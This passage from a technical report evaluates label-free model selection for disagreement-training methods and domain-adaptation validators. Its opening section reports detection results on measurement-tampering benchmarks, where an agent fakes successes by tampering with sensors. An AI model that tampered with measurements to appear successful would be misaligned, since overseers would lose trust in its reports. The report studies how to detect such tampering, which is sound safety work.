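The best method on both tasks was a probe for evidence of tampering. It learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other, so it needs cases in which an agent tampered with some measurements but not others. Its AUC was 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE nearly matched it on the first task but not on the second. On the second task, ACE beat two baselines, which were a classifier trained only on trusted examples and a predictor of whether all the measurements would be positive. DivDis, tuned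 in the same way, beat both baselines on both tasks but trailed ACE, mostly on Generated Stories.

This is a good result for a method that ignores the untrusted measurements, and ACE might still work against an agent careful enough to leave no contradictions. The gaps between methods should be interpreted with some caution, though. The benchmark's creators had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that small differences in training explain the change.

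The test also relies on knowledge of the target data. The direction of disagreement came from the definition of the task. The version of ACE in this test assumes a mix rate of at least 0.1, and Daniels and colleagues note that about 10% of the untrusted examples are fake successes. They do not say that this figure led to the bound, but the two match almost exactly, and they do not report using their own estimation procedure here. In a real deployment, nobody knows how often tampering occurs. If an agent tampered in 2% of cases, a bound of 0.1 would push the heads to disagree about many honest successes.

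There is also no ACE run tuned on target labels, so the test shows that label-free tuning was good enough to beat the baselines, but not how much accuracy ACE lost by tuning without those labels.

### Scores from domain adaptation

Researchers in unsupervised domain adaptation have long looked for *validators*, functions that score each checkpoint without using target labels so that the developer can keep the best-scoring one. Musgrave and colleagues write that most papers in the field instead select checkpoints with the oracle, which uses target labels, although the task assumes that these labels do not exist.

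Unlike total validation loss, the validators evaluate one classifier at a time. Under a complete spurious correlation, this brings back the problem of the two developers, and each family of validators fails differently.

*Importance weighting* estimates the target error from source examples. If $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is how much more common an input is in the target data than in the source data, then

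$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell],$$

as long as every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. In practice, a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs supplies the weights. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes deep embedded validation (DEV), a variant that predates Musgrave and colleagues' 2022 benchmark. It computes the weights from the network's own features and uses the fact that they should average 1 to reduce the noise in the estimate. The paper reports that models chosen by DEV approach those chosen with target labels.

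A complete correlation breaks the condition because the source data contain no cows on sand to weight. An animal classifier and a background classifier both make no errors on the source photographs, so both get an estimated target error of zero whatever the weights are. However, the average weight does depend on the mix rate, and equals one minus that rate. If the target contains all four kinds of photograph equally often, cows on grass and camels on sand each get a weight of 0.5, so the average is 0.5 instead of 1. A developer could calculate the mix rate from this average if source and target photographs differed in no other way, but this is rarely true of real images.

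*Entropy* scores favor confident models. The validator averages $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ over the target inputs, where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$, and selects the model with the lowest value. Musgrave and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model scores well, such as one that puts every input in the same class. Other scores, such as InfoMax and one based on the singular values of the prediction matrix (BNM), also reward variety in the predictions. A background classifier makes confident and varied predictions on target photographs, so these scores do not penalize it.

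*Clustering* scores check whether the target features form groups. Musgrave and colleagues' ClassAMI clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted labels. Soft neighborhood density (SND) is higher when features have many close neighbors, so a network that maps every input to the same place can wrongly score well. A network that has learned the background instead of the animal will group its features by background, and its predictions will match those groups. If the background is easier to learn, its clusters may be better separated than those of a network that has learned the animal.

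*Proxy risk* is the closest to the methods in this report. It trains a second "check" model to fit the source data, align the two domains and disagree with the checkpoint on target inputs. If the check model succeeds, the checkpoint is probably unreliable. The score uses the same worst-case argument as D-BAT. It requires a new training run for every checkpoint, which is why Musgrave and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. Under a complete correlation, an animal classifier and a background classifier get the same score. The check model can contradict either one by following the other feature, and it disagrees on a fraction $r$ of the target inputs in both cases.

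Proxy risk can still show a developer that the source labels don't determine the answer. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to agree with the labels on familiar data and disagree on new data, to test whether the new data differ in a harmful way. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes related work by Rosenfeld and Garg that uses the same idea to bound error on shifted data. Because these methods can't maximize disagreement directly, they minimize a smooth substitute loss. The paper argues that the substitutes, including the one in the shift test, are inconsistent, meaning that the model that minimizes the substitute need not be the one that disagrees most. A bound or test that relies on such a model can therefore underestimate how large the disagreement could be.

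### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) measures how often two networks trained by the same procedure make different predictions on fresh unlabeled data. If both networks have a test error of ε, this disagreement rate could be anything from 0 to 2ε, but in the paper's experiments it is close enough to ε to reflect small changes in width, depth or batch size.

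The explanation is calibration. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all networks trained this way would answer "cow" on a given image. Two independent networks disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the networks are calibrated as a group, then among images with this value of $q$, a fraction $q$ really are cows. A random network is then wrong with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

which is the same number.

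Could a developer use this to estimate the accuracy of heads trained to disagree? With two classes, exactly one of the two heads is right whenever they differ, so their average error is always

$$\frac{d}{2} + b,$$

where $d$ is the disagreement rate and $b$ is the fraction of inputs on which both are wrong. The estimate "error equals disagreement" therefore requires $b = d/2$. For calibrated, independently trained networks this holds, since both are wrong with probability $q(1-q)$.

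Disagreement training breaks the balance. A perfect animal head and a perfect background head at a mix rate of 0.5 have $d = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, so the estimated error is 50%, while the true errors are 0% and 50%. For a D-BAT pair that disagrees on everything, the estimate is 100% and the average error is 50%. Two ordinary networks that both learned the background have $d = 0$ and an estimated error of zero, although both are wrong on half of the target photographs. These two networks are as independent as the theory requires, but the group is not calibrated because every network makes the same mistake.

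The estimate is even less useful for choosing a diversity weight. The weight changes $d$ directly, so a developer who picked the setting with the lowest estimated error would pick a weight near zero. Comparing matching heads across runs with different random seeds would avoid this, since nothing trains those heads to differ. But this comparison measures consistency, like the agreement score that Benoit and colleagues computed, and a background head can be perfectly consistent.

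Agreement can also be used to compare each candidate with the consensus of many models. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) compared several label-free rules on sets of candidate models. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera images, choosing the model that agreed best with an ensemble gave a selection error of 0.9, versus 9.8 for choosing by source accuracy. On a shift from photographs to sketches, the two rules were nearly equal, at 0.4 and 0.5.

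*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further for brain scans and chest X-rays. The method uses each of thirteen validators to pick one checkpoint from every algorithm, averages the predictions of the picked checkpoints, and selects the single checkpoint that agrees best with that average. Over seven transfer tasks it averaged 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best individual validator and 90.8% for the oracle. Averaging over all checkpoints, without using validators to pick them first, reached 83.0%.

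Consensus works when most candidates are mostly right and their errors differ. Neither condition is guaranteed for diverse heads trained under a complete correlation. Suppose a developer trains ten DivDis runs. In six, one head follows the animal and the other follows the background, while in the remaining four, both heads follow the background. With 6 animal heads and 14 background heads, the consensus follows the background on every photograph where the two conflict. At a mix rate of 0.5, the heads of a failed run agree with the consensus 100% of the time and those of a successful run 75% of the time on average, so selecting the run that agrees most with the consensus would choose a failed one.

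### How validators compare with the oracle

Domain adaptation benchmarks show how well label-free selection works when the source labels are informative about the target. An early one, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), found that none of its validators correlated well with target accuracy when they had to choose checkpoints, settings and algorithms together. Low source accuracy predicted low target accuracy, but high source accuracy didn't guarantee high target accuracy. It helped to discard models whose source accuracy was below 98% of an unadapted model's. Even then, the accuracy lost by using a validator instead of the oracle was usually larger than the difference between the best algorithm and the baseline.

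Musgrave and colleagues then compared validators on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms across 31 transfer tasks. Source accuracy had the best average for six of the ten algorithms and for two of the four groups of tasks. BNM was best on the other two groups, where source accuracy did poorly, and the three best pairs of algorithm and validator all used ClassAMI. SND was consistently the worst. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) added scores that measure the distance between source and target features or the rank of the feature matrix, and it notes that common adaptation losses can also serve as validators. Total validation loss applies the same idea.

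In the most recent comparison, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, a second study by the Xiong group, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained over 80,000 checkpoints for eleven transfer tasks in brain, chest and eye imaging and scored them with 13 validators. The table shows target accuracy in percent for three tasks and the average of all eleven. "Best validator" is the one that did best on that task. Identifying it requires target labels, so the gap in practice is larger.

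| Task | Best validator | Ensemble of validators' choices | Smallest label budget | Largest label budget | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 85.7 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| Chest X-rays, RSNA to Child CXR | 79.1 | 80.0 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| Chest X-rays, CRD to LDD | 74.9 | 55.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Average of eleven tasks | 78.2 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

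The label budgets ranged from 5 to 25 scans for the brain tasks and from 1% to 5% of the target validation set for the others. Selecting with this modest number of labels beat every label-free rule on average, though not by much. The selection was among more than a thousand checkpoints per task, many close in accuracy, which is harder than choosing between two well-separated heads.

Some of the 6.4-point average gap between the best validator and the oracle is score inflation, because the oracle selected and scored models on the same images. The brain tasks have only about 100 target scans, which gives a 90% accuracy a standard error of 3 points, so the best of a thousand checkpoints will look better than it is. The four chest X-ray tasks use much larger datasets and still have an average gap of 5.8 points, so most of their gap is probably real.

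For disagreement-based methods, the most important finding is that the validators were unstable. On the same transfer task, the BNM score had a rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. ClassAMI's correlation went from 0.53 on one task to −0.51 on another with the same algorithm. Source loss had a correlation of 0.57 across the checkpoints of one algorithm, but −0.04 when the best-scoring checkpoints of all the algorithms were pooled. Total validation loss works well for ACE on five benchmarks, but it may therefore fail on a sixth. It also can't be used to choose between ACE, DivDis and D-BAT, because each has a different disagreement loss and the totals are not comparable.

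### Independent tests of ACE's rule

No one other than Daniels and colleagues appears to have published a test of total validation loss on ACE, or of their estimate of the mix rate. Benoit and colleagues studied DivDis and D-BAT before ACE existed. The two medical imaging studies by Xiong and colleagues leave out ACE, DivDis and D-BAT.

Of the methods in those studies, MCD is the most similar to ACE. It also trains two classifiers to disagree on unlabeled target data, but then changes the shared features until they agree again, so its goal is one good classifier rather than two different ones. On the ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 task, the MCD checkpoints chosen by eight validators ranged from 59.2% to 83.3% accuracy, while the oracle's choice had 87.4%. Source loss chose a checkpoint with 81.5% accuracy, and ClassAMI chose the one with 59.2%. Xiong and colleagues did not select MCD checkpoints by MCD's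 own training loss, which would have been the closest parallel to ACE's rule.
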